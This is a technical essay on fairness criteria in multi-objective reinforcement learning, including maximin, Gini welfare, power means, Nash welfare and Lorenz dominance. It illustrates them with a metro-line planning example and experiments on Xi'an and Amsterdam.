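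Harsanyi is right that numbers alone make no moral difference, but Rawls has a better reason to exclude these cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains, Rawls's "least advantaged" are people who take a full part in economic cooperation and have the lowest incomes. Other principles cover the care of people with serious disabilities or illnesses. This defends the difference principle but does not help a planner who applies maxmin directly to medical care or transport.

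Maxmin is easier to justify when the lowest value determines how well the whole system works. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a cloud computing job in which the next task cannot start until several others have finished. Speeding up the slowest task is then the only way to start the next one sooner.

Even Harsanyi accepts maximin as a practical approximation in fields such as taxation, because it requires less detailed comparison of people's well-being. He says that if a study based on maximin recommends a top tax rate of 50%, a utilitarian can conclude that the rate should be no higher.

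### A guaranteed floor

A planner can also protect the worst-off group by setting a floor, which is a minimum return for every group, and choosing the policy with the highest total return among those that meet it. For the metro, the choice depends on the floor as follows.

| Floor | Line selected | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | Line 1 | 84 |
| Above 4, up to 12 | Line 2 | 80 |
| Above 12, up to 18 | Line 3 | 62 |
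| Above 18, up to 19 | Line 4 | 57 |
| Above 19 | None | – |

Compared with line 1, a floor of 12 triples C's service and lowers the total by only 4 points. Raising the floor from 12 to 18 gives C another 6 points but lowers the total by 18.

A floor on each group's return is also easy to add to the linear programme. The planner replaces c with a fixed number and maximises the sum of the returns. In the dual, each group then has a weight of 1, plus an extra amount if lowering its floor would raise the total.

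Political philosophers have debated a similar rule for whole societies, which guarantees basic liberties, fair opportunities and a decent minimum income, and maximises average utility above that minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Rawls found this "restricted utility" much harder to argue against than plain utilitarianism. The maximin rule makes sense only if the alternatives could lead to intolerable outcomes, and a decent minimum prevents those. Rawls later accepted that the maximin rule could not justify the difference principle by itself.

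Rawls relied instead on reciprocity, the idea that the better-off should gain only in ways that also benefit the worst-off. Once a society has secured its guaranteed minimum, further gains for the rich may not help the poor and may even come at their expense. He feared that this would produce a discouraged underclass that depended on welfare and took no part in public life. That prediction concerns how people respond to the institutions they live under, so it has little bearing on a single metro line.

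Rawls also objected that people will keep disagreeing about how high the floor should be, and this applies to the metro. Raising the floor from 12 to 13 changes the choice from line 2 to line 3 and lowers the total by 18 points, so the planner needs an independent reason for the number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two possible standards for incomes, one-third of the median or the lowest amount that meets basic needs. For a metro, the planner might work out how much service people need to reach jobs and hospitals.

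Even with a well-chosen floor, a tiny difference in one group's score can decide the outcome. With a floor of 12, the planner would have to reject a line that gave C 11.9, however much it gave A and B. The worst-off group has the same absolute priority that Harsanyi objected to until it reaches the floor, after which a point for that group counts no more than a point for the best-off.

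## Welfare functions between the sum and the minimum

Priority for the worse-off can also fade gradually instead of stopping at a floor. A planner can count gains to every group but give them more weight when the group has less, with one formula setting the weights. *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) connects this approach with prioritarianism, the view in moral philosophy that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. It describes two families of formulas, generalized Gini welfare, in which the weight on a group's return depends on the group's rank, and the power means, in which it depends on how much the group has.

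### Generalized Gini welfare

The economist John Weymark set out this formula in 1981. The planner sorts the returns from lowest to highest and multiplies them by decreasing weights:

G(v) = w₁v₍₁₎ + w₂v₍₂₎ + … + wₙv₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

Here v₍₁₎ is the lowest return, v₍ₙ₎ is the highest, and the weights add up to 1. The name comes from the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. With three groups, weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 give the average return multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. Weymark's version allows any decreasing weights.

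With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, metro line 2 scores 0.6 × 12 + 0.3 × 28 + 0.1 × 40 = 19.6, the highest of the five. Line 3 scores 19.2, so a small change in the weights could reverse the choice.

The rule is impartial because it assigns weights by rank rather than by group. The weight of 0.6 goes to whichever group is worst off, which is group C under line 2 and group A under line 5. The planner can also find the score by calculating the weighted total for every way of assigning the three weights to the three groups and taking the lowest.

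Siddique and colleagues (2020) point out that the formula meets all three requirements for a fair rule and comes close to the other rules at its extremes. It approximates the plain average when the weights are nearly equal, maxmin when almost all the weight is on the lowest return, and leximin when each weight is vastly larger than the next.

### Nash welfare and the power means

The power mean of n returns is

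Mₚ(v) = ((v₁ᵖ + v₂ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 the power mean is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the returns. This is called Nash welfare after the mathematician John Nash, whose 1950 solution for bargaining between two people maximises the product of their gains. As p falls towards minus infinity, the power mean approaches the lowest return. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that the power mean satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle for every p below 1.

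| Metro line | p = 1 | p = 0 | p = −2 | p → −∞ | Gini (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | **28** | 16.9 | 6.8 | 4 | 14.4 |
| Line 2 | 26.7 | **23.8** | 18.4 | 12 | **19.6** |
| Line 3 | 20.7 | 20.5 | **20.2** | 18 | 19.2 |
| Line 4 | 19 | 19 | 19 | **19** | 19 |
| Line 5 | 25 | 19.6 | 14.2 | 10 | 15.5 |

As p falls, the best choice changes from line 1 to line 2 at about p = 0.83, to line 3 at about −1.2 and to line 4 at about −17.5. Line 5 is not the best choice at any value of p.

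The scores are in the same units as the returns. At p = 0, line 1 scores 16.9, so the planner considers it exactly as good as a line that serves 16.9% of every group's demand. The economist Anthony Atkinson built a measure of inequality on this idea in 1970. His index, 1 − Mₚ/M₁, is the share of the total that the planner would give up to have the rest divided equally. At p = 0, the index is about 0.40 for line 1 and 0.11 for line 2. Atkinson's parameter, ε, equals 1 − p.

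Engineers who share out capacity in communication networks use the same family under the name alpha-fairness, in a form that Jeonghoon Mo and Jean Walrand published in 2000. They maximise the sum over groups of

v^(1−α) / (1 − α), or log v when α = 1

The α-fair welfare function ranks positive returns exactly as the power mean does when α = 1 − p. Setting α = 0 gives the sum, α = 1 gives Nash welfare, and the function approaches maxmin as α grows. For example, p = −2 corresponds to α = 3. *FairDICE* uses this form to set how strongly a learning system should favour groups with lower returns.

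Power means give a worse-off group more relative weight as the gap widens, while the Gini weights depend only on rank. Under line 1, group C has 4 and group A has 60. At p = 0, a small gain to C counts 15 times as much as an equal gain to A, because A has 15 times as much. Under line 3, where C has 18 and A has 24, a gain to C counts only 1.3 times as much. With the Gini weights above, it counts 6 times as much in both cases, because C is last and A is first. A planner who cares mainly about severe deprivation therefore has reason to prefer a power mean.

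### Which axioms single out the power means

Cousins and colleagues trace the case for the power means to results by the economists Gérard Debreu and Terence Gorman. For three or more groups with positive returns, the power means are the only rankings that satisfy all of these conditions:

- Pareto efficiency and impartiality.
- Continuity: if one return vector is better than another, it stays better after a small enough change to either.
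- Separability: a group that gets the same return from two policies has no effect on which of them ranks higher.
- Scale independence: multiplying every group's return by the same positive number does not change the ranking.

Separability makes the score a sum with one term for each group, and impartiality makes every term the same function. Scale independence then requires that function to be a power or the logarithm. The Pigou–Dalton principle restricts the exponent p to values below 1. Maxmin is the limit of this family but not a member, because it violates Pareto efficiency.

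Generalized Gini welfare violates separability. Suppose a planner has to choose between giving A and B returns of 12 and 20 or returns of 10 and 25, and neither option affects C. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the choice still depends on C:

| Return of group C | A and B get 12 and 20 | A and B get 10 and 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 17.2 | **17.5** |
| 5 | **8.6** | 8.5 |

When C has 40, A is the worst-off group and B is in the middle, so A's weight is twice B's. When C has 5, A is in the middle and B is the best-off group, so A's weight is three times B's.

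Whether this is a fault depends on why the planner favours the worse-off. Derek Parfit, who gave prioritarianism its best-known statement, held that people's claims depend on how badly off they are in absolute terms, not on how they compare with others. That view supports separability and therefore the power means. Someone who objects to gaps between groups can reasonably say that C's position matters and reject the axiom.

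### Changing one group's units

Nash welfare is the only power mean whose ranking stays the same when one group's returns are measured in different units. If the city records C's service per thousand journeys and the other groups' service per hundred, C's returns become 40, 120, 180, 190 and 150. The sum then switches from line 1 to line 4, maxmin from line 4 to line 2, and the power mean with p = −2 from line 3 to line 2. Nash welfare still selects line 2, because every line's product has grown by the same factor of 10.

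Fan and colleagues tested this in a simulated world of 25 squares, where agents collected gold, gems and swords. They trained one agent to maximise Nash welfare and another to maximise a weighted sum. When every item was worth 10, the weighted-sum agent tended to neglect swords. When they raised the value of a sword to 50, that agent gathered swords and ignored gems. The Nash agent collected roughly the same mixture both times.

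Nash welfare is useful when the groups' rewards have no common scale, as when one group's reward measures waiting time and another's measures cost. But if the scale is meaningful, Nash welfare discards some of the information in it, because it depends only on proportional changes. Raising one group from 1% to 2% exactly offsets cutting another from 60% to 30%.

Zero and negative returns are also a problem for the product. If one group gets nothing, the product is zero however well or badly the others do. Fan and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to each return before taking logarithms, though the result is no longer exactly scale invariant. They also consider only policies whose total returns are not negative. The Gini formula works with zero and negative returns, so it can handle a traffic system that scores each road by the negative of its total waiting time.

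### Why step-by-step learning goes wrong

Ordinary algorithms improve a policy one decision at a time, assuming the rest of the policy stays fixed. Cousins and colleagues show how this can fail. In their example, a system repeatedly chooses which of two groups to give 1 unit, and the planner wants to maximise the lower of the two groups' returns.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the current policy always favours the first group. Under this policy, later choices add (9, 0). Favouring the first group now would give a total of (10, 0), while favouring the second would give (9, 1), which has a higher minimum. The updated policy therefore always favours the second group, and the next update switches it back for the same reason. The algorithm never reaches the best memoryless policy, which chooses between the groups with a fair coin toss at each step. Nash welfare leads to the same oscillation, since the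 products are 0 and 9.

The right action can also depend on what each group has already received. Siddique and colleagues (2026) give an example with Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Two groups have already received (10, 0), and the system's last choice is between giving them (0, 10) and (5, 5).

| Final action | Score of the future rewards alone | Final totals | Score of the totals |
|---|---|---|---|
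| (0, 10) | 2 | (10, 10) | **10** |
| (5, 5) | **5** | (15, 5) | 7 |

A system that considers only future rewards chooses (5, 5), which splits those rewards equally but leaves the first group with three times the second group's total. If the system also counts past rewards, it chooses (0, 10), which makes the totals equal.

Memory is most valuable when the same state can follow different histories. In an example from Fan and colleagues, one of n groups, chosen at random, first receives 1 unit. The system then has to leave out one group and give 1 unit to each of the others. If it has stored which group received the first unit, it leaves that group out, and every group ends with 1. Otherwise it leaves out the right group only once in n attempts. The rest of the time some group ends with nothing and Nash welfare is 0, so the average over many runs is 1/n instead of 1, a 90% loss with ten groups.

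A policy needs memory here because the planner scores each run separately. If the planner scores average returns instead, leaving out a random group gets a perfect score in this example, because each group averages 1. Siddique and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for average returns, some policy without memory is always optimal, although it may have to choose actions at random.

### How a system can keep count

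The usual remedy is to make the rewards that each group has received so far part of the state. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, then replace the reward for each step with the increase in welfare that the step produces:

new reward = F(past rewards + reward now) − F(past rewards)

These increases add up exactly to the welfare of the whole run, so standard algorithms can maximise it. In the earlier example, two stretches of line each serve 9% of a group's demand, and well-being is the square root of the percentage served. The first stretch adds 3 and the second about 1.24, which gives the correct total of about 4.24.

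Fan and colleagues instead have their system learn a list of expected future rewards for each action in each state, with one entry per group. Before it acts, the system adds each list to the rewards the groups have received so far and takes the action whose totals have the highest Nash welfare. Fan and colleagues prove that the lists converge, but not that the resulting policy is the best one.

The extra information makes learning harder because a single square on a map becomes a separate state for every combination of past rewards. Fan and colleagues also prove that finding a policy with the highest average Nash welfare per run is NP-hard, even if the answer only has to be within some fixed factor of the best. No known algorithm can therefore solve every large case efficiently. Their proof treats the division of indivisible items as a decision process in which each state is an item and each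 action gives it to one person.

*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) bounds the total welfare lost while a system learns by trial and error to maximize Nash welfare. These bounds grow exponentially with the number of people affected. Some of this growth may come from the scale on which welfare is measured, since Nash welfare is a product of n people's returns and can itself grow exponentially with n.

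### From early experiments to recent ones

In 2020, Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard deep-learning algorithms to generalized Gini welfare. The system estimates each group's return separately, sorts the estimates, and gives the largest weight to the lowest. It then adjusts the policy to raise the weighted sum. If another group becomes the worst off, the largest weight moves to that group.

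They tested this in three simulations, with each weight half the size of the one before:

- Two endangered species, sea otters and the abalone they eat, over ten simulated years (2 objectives).
- The traffic lights at a crossroads with eight lanes (4 objectives).
- The sharing of bandwidth in a data centre (16 objectives).

The Gini versions had higher Gini scores than the originals in all three, and their returns were less spread out. Their averages were lower, as expected, since the originals maximise the average. In the species simulation, the densities of otters and abalone were much closer together. The weights in the data centre strongly favoured the worst-off computer, which carried about half of the total weight and 32,768 times as much as the best-off.

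Two years later, Fan and colleagues trained a simulated taxi to serve several routes, each of which stood for a group. The taxi could carry one passenger at a time and earned 30 for each delivery. They compared their Nash method with three alternatives over 50 runs:

- the best weighted sum they could find
- their own method without memory of past rewards
- a rota that concentrated on one route for 227 steps before moving to the next

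In the taxi task, the Nash method with memory had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total. The weighted sum had the highest total but the lowest Nash welfare, because no set of weights made the taxi serve every route. The rota came close to the Nash method in this task, but did worse on Nash welfare in the world of gold, gems and swords, where it passed over nearby items of the wrong kind.

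More recent work has tried to learn from existing records, which matters in medicine and other fields where trial and error would be dangerous. *FairDICE* (2025) appeared to do this well, but Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, found a serious mistake in its code. The method is meant to imitate some recorded actions more than others, depending on how much they contribute to welfare. In tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a simulated robot, the code gave every recorded action the same weight, so the system just copied the data. The original researchers confirmed the error.

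After correcting it, Adema and colleagues found that the method could learn fairer policies than copying. It also showed promise in a simulated society of 100 people in five groups, where groups that had received more got better options later. But the results depended heavily on a setting that controls how closely the system follows the data, and the best value varied across tasks with no clear pattern. Choosing that value normally requires trying policies out, which learning from records is supposed to avoid.

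*AETDICE* extends this approach to policies with memory. In one test, a taxi served two groups of passengers. At step 25 of one run, the taxi had served the first group three times. The policy with memory, which maximised welfare in each run, then switched to the second group, while the policy that maximised the welfare of average returns continued with the first. Over 100 runs, the policy with memory consistently served both groups, while the other served only one group in each run and balanced them only on average.

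The 2026 experiments by Siddique and colleagues also support using memory. The researchers trained systems that can adapt to different Gini weights, with and without a record of past rewards, and the record raised the Gini score in the species simulation. The score rose further when the systems could also make random choices.

Keeping track of past deliveries is harder when several machines share a task, because each may lack information about what the others have delivered. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-agent Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return*, simulated a fleet dividing limited supplies fairly among different types of household. Machines that tracked only their own deliveries were as fair as machines given the fleet's total, and more efficient. This works only if the designer can divide the fleet's reward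 into a part for each machine.

### Is the parameter arbitrary?

Critics can fairly ask why a planner should use p = −2 rather than −1 or −3, since the choice can decide which line the city builds and data about the metro can't show which value is correct. The same objection applies to Gini weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Defenders reply that nobody can avoid choosing a parameter. Cousins and colleagues point out that both families contain equal weighting and maxmin as extreme cases. A planner who adds up the returns has chosen p = 1, and one who looks only at the worst-off group has chosen p = minus infinity. Cousins and colleagues add that society, including governments and the groups affected, should make this choice rather than the designers of an algorithm. The designers would build systems that can maximise whichever welfare function society selects.

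The reply shows that the sum and the minimum need a defence too. Harsanyi offered a general argument for the sum, and Rawls offered one for the minimum. Scale invariance is a reason to choose Nash welfare, but no comparable argument singles out p = −2.

A planner can still give p a clear meaning by asking how large a loss to one group would be acceptable for a small gain to another. Suppose one group has 40% of its demand served and another has 20%. For small changes, the power mean allows the better-off group to lose about 2^(1−p) points for each point the worse-off group gains. That is 1 point at p = 1, 2 points at p = 0 and 8 points at p = −2, while maxmin sets no limit. A city council that would accept a loss of 2 points but not 8 has ruled out maxmin and p = −2 without discussing p. The Gini weights allow a loss of 2, 3 or 6 points, depending on where the third group, C, ranks, so the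 council would have to know C's rank before answering.

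## Lorenz dominance, which keeps a set of fair policies

A planner who cannot justify p = −2 over p = −1 may still be able to rule out some policies. Perny and colleagues argue that a rule such as maxmin expresses a very specific idea of fairness, which a planner can defend only with precise information about what people want. They propose the more cautious approach of discarding clearly unfair policies and letting someone choose among the rest. Michailidis and colleagues apply this idea to reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. They object to fixing a formula before training, because the system may then never learn policies that people would have preferred. Both papers use a test called Lorenz dominance, which requires no weights.

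### Comparing running totals

The test comes from the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how much of a country's income goes to the poorest tenth of the population, the poorest fifth and so on. The planner sorts a return vector from lowest to highest and adds up the entries one at a time. The running totals form the Lorenz vector:

L(v) = (v₍₁₎, v₍₁₎ + v₍₂₎, …, v₍₁₎ + v₍₂₎ + … + v₍ₙ₎)

One policy Lorenz-dominates another if none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher. The policies that no other policy Lorenz-dominates make up the Lorenz front. These are the running totals for the five metro lines:

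| Metro line | Worst-off group | Two worst-off groups | All three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 4 | 24 | 84 |
| Line 2 | 12 | 40 | 80 |
| Line 3 | 18 | 38 | 62 |
| Line 4 | 19 | 38 | 57 |
| Line 5 | 10 | 25 | 75 |

Line 2 has a higher figure than line 5 in every column, so line 5 is removed. The other four lines stay. Line 1 has the highest figure in the last column, line 2 in the middle column and line 4 in the first. Line 3 stays because only line 4 does at least as well in the first column, and line 4 has a lower total.

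We can get from line 5 to line 2 by steps that are acceptable under the three requirements for a fair rule, although residents of B may protest because line 5 serves 50% of their demand and line 2 only 28%. Line 5's returns, from lowest to highest, are 10, 15 and 50. Moving 2 points from the best-off group to the worst-off and 8 to the middle one gives 12, 23 and 40. Raising the middle group by 5, without lowering the others, gives 12, 28 and 40. Line 2 has these same returns but for different groups, which makes no difference under impartiality.

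Perny and colleagues cite a theorem that such a sequence of transfers and free improvements exists whenever one return vector Lorenz-dominates another. Conversely, a free improvement or a transfer that narrows a gap always produces a vector that Lorenz-dominates the original. Lorenz dominance therefore makes only the comparisons that follow from the requirements. Every welfare function that meets them, including every generalized Gini formula and every power mean with p below 1, must rank line 2 above line 5. This is why line 5 was never the best choice at any value of p. A planner can discard it without settling on a formula, provided that the groups should count equally. (When C had half of the city's residents, line 5 had the highest average per person.)

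The running totals are amounts, while the usual Lorenz curve shows shares. Line 4 gives each group exactly a third of its total, so it would beat every other line if we compared shares. It doesn't dominate any of the others when we compare amounts, because its total is the lowest of the five.

### A looser test

Michailidis and colleagues add a parameter λ, between 0 and 1, that makes the test less strict. Let σ(v) be the return vector sorted from lowest to highest. A policy with returns v λ-Lorenz-dominates one with returns v′ if

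λσ(v) + (1 − λ)L(v) Pareto-dominates λσ(v′) + (1 − λ)L(v′)

At λ = 0 this is ordinary Lorenz dominance, and at λ = 1 it compares the sorted returns directly. Values in between mix the two, which is hard to interpret, but a little algebra gives a plainer condition. Let Dₖ be the lead of v over v′ in the kth running total, with D₀ = 0. The kth sorted entries then differ by Dₖ − Dₖ₋₁, so the kth entries of the two mixtures differ by

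λ(Dₖ − Dₖ₋₁) + (1 − λ)Dₖ = Dₖ − λDₖ₋₁

For v to dominate, this must never be negative, so each lead must be at least λ times the one before. A policy that does more for the worse-off groups can therefore do less for the better-off ones and still dominate, as long as it keeps at least a share λ of its lead at each step.

Line 2's leads over line 5 are 2, 15 and 5. The lead shrinks from 15 to 5 at the last step because the best-off group gets 40 from line 2 and 50 from line 5. One-third of the lead remains, so line 2 dominates line 5 only if λ is at most 1/3. Above that, line 5 returns to the set and the planner can choose from all five lines.

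Michailidis and colleagues prove that the sets are nested. For any 0 ≤ λ₁ ≤ λ₂ ≤ 1,

Lorenz front ⊆ λ₁-Lorenz front ⊆ λ₂-Lorenz front ⊆ Pareto front

This follows from the condition on leads. The first lead cannot be negative, so none of the later ones can be either, and a lead that is at least λ₂ times the previous one is also at least λ₁ times it. Any policy that drops out at the higher value, λ₂, therefore also drops out at the lower value, λ₁. A planner can start with λ = 0 and raise it without losing any option.

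The paper describes λ as moving between Lorenz and Pareto dominance, but λ = 1 need not give the whole Pareto front, because it still ignores which group gets which return. In the paper's example, neither (4, 2) nor (1, 3) Pareto-dominates the other, but sorting them gives (2, 4) and (1, 3), and the first is higher in both places. Suppose the city had a sixth metro line that served 3% of A's demand, 19% of B's and 59% of C's. It would be on the Pareto front, because no other line serves more than 19% of C's demand. But line 1's sorted returns are 4, 20 and 60, each one point higher than the sixth line's, so the sixth line would be excluded at every value of λ. Residents of C, who get 4% from line 1, might reasonably want the sixth line on the list.

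Michailidis and colleagues present λ as a control over the degree of fairness, and illustrate it with two metro lines for three groups. The line for λ = 0 serves 52, 61 and 47 ten-thousandths of the groups' demand, and the line for λ = 1 serves 33, 63 and 50. The second line has both a lower total (146 against 160) and a lower minimum (33 against 47). It stays in the set at λ = 1 only because its best-off group gets 63 instead of 61. When the groups' shares are added up from the worst-off to the best-off, the first line leads by 14, 16 and 14 at the three steps, so the second line would drop out at any λ up to 0.875.

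The policy with the greatest total benefit is already on the list at λ = 0, and raising λ can add policies that are worse in both equality and total benefit. Raising λ is therefore not a way to trade equality for total benefit.

### The greatest total always stays

The last running total is the total benefit, so no policy can Lorenz-dominate another that has a higher total. If one policy has the greatest total, it always stays in the set, however unequal it is. If several share the greatest total, each can be dominated only by another of them, so at least one stays.

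The leximin choice also stays in the set. Suppose some policy Lorenz-dominated it. At the first running total where the two differ, the dominating policy would be ahead. Their sorted returns would match before that point, and the dominating policy's return there would be higher. Leximin would then have ranked that policy above its own choice, which is a contradiction.

By the nesting theorem, both results hold for every value of λ. The metro planner is left with four lines. Equal weighting selects line 1, maxmin selects line 4, and the other two are in between. If the city could also build a line that served 85% of A's demand and none of B's or C's, that line would be on the Lorenz front too, because its total of 85 is one point higher than line 1's.

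Michailidis and colleagues acknowledge the problem, using the return vectors (8, 0) and (3, 4) as an example. The running totals are (0, 8) and (3, 7), so neither dominates the other. The paper calls (8, 0) an undesirable target because it is so unfair, and attributes the problem to one objective being very large. The size of that objective matters only because it raises the total. The vector (7, 0) is nearly as lopsided, but (3, 4) dominates it, since both add up to 7. A policy that gives one group nothing can therefore stay in the set because the other group gets one extra unit.

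This is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of a fair policy as one that no other policy Lorenz-dominates, under which (8, 0) is fair. The test is better understood as a first screening. It removes policies that nobody who accepts the three requirements could defend, but it does not determine whether a gain to the worst-off group is worth a loss in total benefit. Since λ can only loosen the test, a planner who wants to exclude line 1 needs another rule, such as a floor of 12.

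### How many policies remain

Lorenz dominance is useful in practice because it usually leaves fewer policies to choose from than Pareto dominance does. In the three-choice decision process from Perny and colleagues, only two of the eight Pareto-optimal vectors, (3, 4) and (4, 3), are on the Lorenz front. With 20 choices, the Pareto front has more than a million vectors and the Lorenz front still has two. All the vectors have the same total, so each step towards the middle takes from one objective exactly what it gives to the other.

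The list can still be long when raising the worse-off objective lowers the other by more. Perny and colleagues construct a second decision process in which each point gained by the worse-off objective takes two from the other. A small version has the return vectors (0, 24), (1, 22), (2, 20) and (3, 18). Their running totals are (0, 24), (1, 23), (2, 22) and (3, 21), so none dominates another, and the number of vectors doubles with each further choice. Lorenz dominance shortens the list least in the cases people argue about, where helping the worst-off group reduces the total.

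Perny and colleagues respond by approximating the front with a smaller set of policies. For every policy on the Lorenz front, this set contains one whose running totals all come within a chosen percentage of that policy's totals. They list one version of the second process as having 2³⁰ policies on the front, about a billion, and two policies were enough to approximate it with a tolerance of 10%. They also found that searching for this set directly was much faster than approximating the Pareto front first and then applying the Lorenz test. In random problems with 50 states and three objectives, the direct search took about 5 seconds at the same tolerance, while the two-step method took 169 seconds.

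For a fixed number of groups, the size of the approximate set and the time needed to find it grow only polynomially with the number of states. But the bounds grow exponentially with the number of groups, so they do not guarantee that the method will work for ten groups.

The Pareto front also tends to grow as groups are added, because a policy drops out only if another is at least as good for every group. If returns were random and independent, a given policy would beat another for every group one time in 4 with two groups, but only one time in 1,024 with ten. A system that tries to learn the whole front then has far more policies to learn, which Michailidis and colleagues built their system to avoid.

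### Lorenz Conditioned Networks

The system adapts the Pareto Conditioned Network, which Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé introduced in 2022. Both versions store many policies in a single neural network. The network takes the current state, the number of steps left and a target return vector, and outputs a probability for each action. In the running example, a well-trained network would build line 2 when given the target (40, 28, 12) and line 4 when given (19, 19, 19).

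The network learns from records of its own attempts. Suppose an early, random line returns (5, 9, 2). It is a poor line, but the record correctly shows which moves lead to (5, 9, 2). After training on many such records, the network can attempt targets a little better than anything in the store. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024), in *Lorenz Conditioned Networks for Fair Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the work, set out the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

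1. Take random actions and store a record of each step, including the state, the action, the number of steps left and the return that followed.
2. Pick a return vector from the store that no other stored vector Lorenz-dominates, and raise it by a random amount. The upper limit is the standard deviation of the undominated returns.
3. Give the network this raised vector as its target, build new lines and store what they actually return.
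4. Filter the store, so that better records replace the least useful ones.
5. Train the network to predict the recorded actions from the states and returns, then go back to step 2.

A Pareto Conditioned Network follows the same procedure but uses Pareto dominance in steps 2 and 4, so the Lorenz version differs only in which records it uses as targets and which it keeps.

The filter rescales every group's returns to run from 0 to 1, then measures the straight-line distance from each stored return vector to the nearest undominated one. It removes the farthest records first. If a record is too close to its neighbours, the filter adds a constant to its distance and doubles the result, which keeps near-copies from filling the store.

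Michailidis and colleagues saw two problems with this filter. Training is unstable because the undominated vectors, and so the distances, keep changing as the system finds better lines. Some undominated vectors are also as lopsided as (8, 0). The team therefore tested two versions that measure every distance from a single reference point. The redistributed reference point takes the stored vector with the highest total and divides that total equally, so (8, 0) becomes (4, 4). The mean reference point is the average of all undominated vectors.

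For the five metro lines, the redistributed point is (28, 28, 28) and the mean point is about (36, 22, 13). The table shows each line's distance under the three filters, without the rescaling or the penalty for crowding.

| Metro line | Nearest undominated line | Redistributed point | Mean point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 0 | 40.8 | 26.0 |
| Line 2 | 0 | 20.0 | 7.7 |
| Line 3 | 0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
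| Line 4 | 0 | 15.6 | 17.9 |
| Line 5 | 32.5 | 31.3 | 38.3 |

The original filter would remove line 5 first and treat the other four alike. The redistributed point would remove line 1 before line 5, although no line Lorenz-dominates line 1. The mean point would remove line 5 and then line 1. Both reference points therefore favor some undominated lines over others, which the Lorenz test is designed to avoid. They may keep the system away from vectors like (8, 0), but a planner who wanted to consider line 1 might never see it.

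Siddique and colleagues, who developed a rival method that learns a set of policies using Gini weights, argue that relying on return targets limits the system's ability to adapt to preferences not covered in training. In their tests, which did not include the Lorenz version, Pareto Conditioned Networks did worst in the species simulation and a resource-gathering simulation, and were among the two worst in a web advertising simulation.

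Return targets are also less reliable when outcomes depend on chance. A lucky run links its actions to a high return, even if those actions would usually lead to a low one. The metro problem avoids this difficulty because the same route always serves the same demand.

### Metro lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam

Michailidis and colleagues tested the system on maps of two cities.

| | Xi'an | Amsterdam |
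|---|---|---|
| Grid | 29 × 29 (841 cells) | 35 × 47 (1,645 cells) |
| Steps per line | 20 | 10 |
| Travel demand | Movements of 25 million mobile phones over a month | Estimated from a general law of human mobility |

The researchers used between 2 and 10 house-price groups of equal size. They trained each method for at most 30,000 steps and averaged the results over five runs with different random seeds. They compared their system with a Pareto Conditioned Network and with GPI-LS, a method that learns policies for many different weighted sums. GPI-LS had much lower hypervolume in most cases, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage, because its developers had trained it for more than 200,000 steps on larger problems. It also became so slow with more groups that the researchers ran it with no more than six.

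One measure was hypervolume, the volume of return space that the learned policies dominate. It is higher for sets of policies with high and varied returns, and it does not account for fairness. Another was Sen welfare, named after Amartya Sen, which is the total benefit multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. The table gives the normalized scores for Xi'an.

| Groups | Hypervolume, Pareto network | Hypervolume, Lorenz network | Sen welfare, Pareto network | Sen welfare, Lorenz network |
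|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **0.89** | 0.86 | 0.87 | **0.93** |
| 3 | **0.93** | 0.71 | 0.78 | **0.91** |
| 4 | **0.83** | 0.54 | 0.67 | **0.86** |
| 5 | 0.63 | **0.71** | 0.71 | **0.91** |
| 6 | 0.56 | **0.67** | 0.64 | **0.87** |
| 7 | 0.17 | **0.55** | 0.51 | **0.79** |
| 8 | 0.07 | **0.60** | 0.46 | **0.77** |
| 9 | 0.02 | **0.29** | 0.45 | **0.62** |
| 10 | 0.00 | **0.46** | 0.43 | **0.81** |

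The Pareto network had a higher hypervolume than the Lorenz network with up to four groups, but then fell behind. It scored 0.17 to the Lorenz network's 0.55 with seven groups, and 0.00 to 0.46 with ten. The Pareto network's set of policies grew from fewer than ten with up to three groups to more than sixty with ten. The Lorenz network's set stayed below ten throughout, which is a much more manageable list for a city council.

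Every policy on the Lorenz front is also on the Pareto front, so a perfectly trained Pareto network would always reach at least as high a hypervolume. Its poor scores must therefore come from training. With more groups, more records count as undominated, and the network has to learn many more policies from the same 30,000 steps. The experiment shows that the Lorenz test makes learning easier when the number of training steps is fixed, but it does not show how much of the gap longer training would close.

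The lead on Sen welfare is weaker evidence because, as the researchers say, the system is designed to maximise this measure. Sen welfare is a form of generalized Gini welfare, so the policy with the highest possible score is always on the Lorenz front. The scores confirm that training worked as intended, but they are not an independent test of fairness.

The redistributed reference point had mixed effects. With ten groups in Xi'an, it scored 0.92 on a measure of how well the best policy in each set would serve planners with different group weights, against 0.38 for the original filter and 0.27 for the Pareto network. But its lines had a Gini coefficient of 0.45, which is less equal than the original filter's 0.30 and about the same as the Pareto network's 0.46. This is odd, because the reference point represents perfect equality. Michailidis and colleagues had warned in 2024 that the point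 could be unrealistic, since it depends on a single record and may count against lines that are good but not perfectly equal. The 2026 paper recommends the redistributed version to planners who want many varied policies, and the mean version to those who want strict fairness among many groups.

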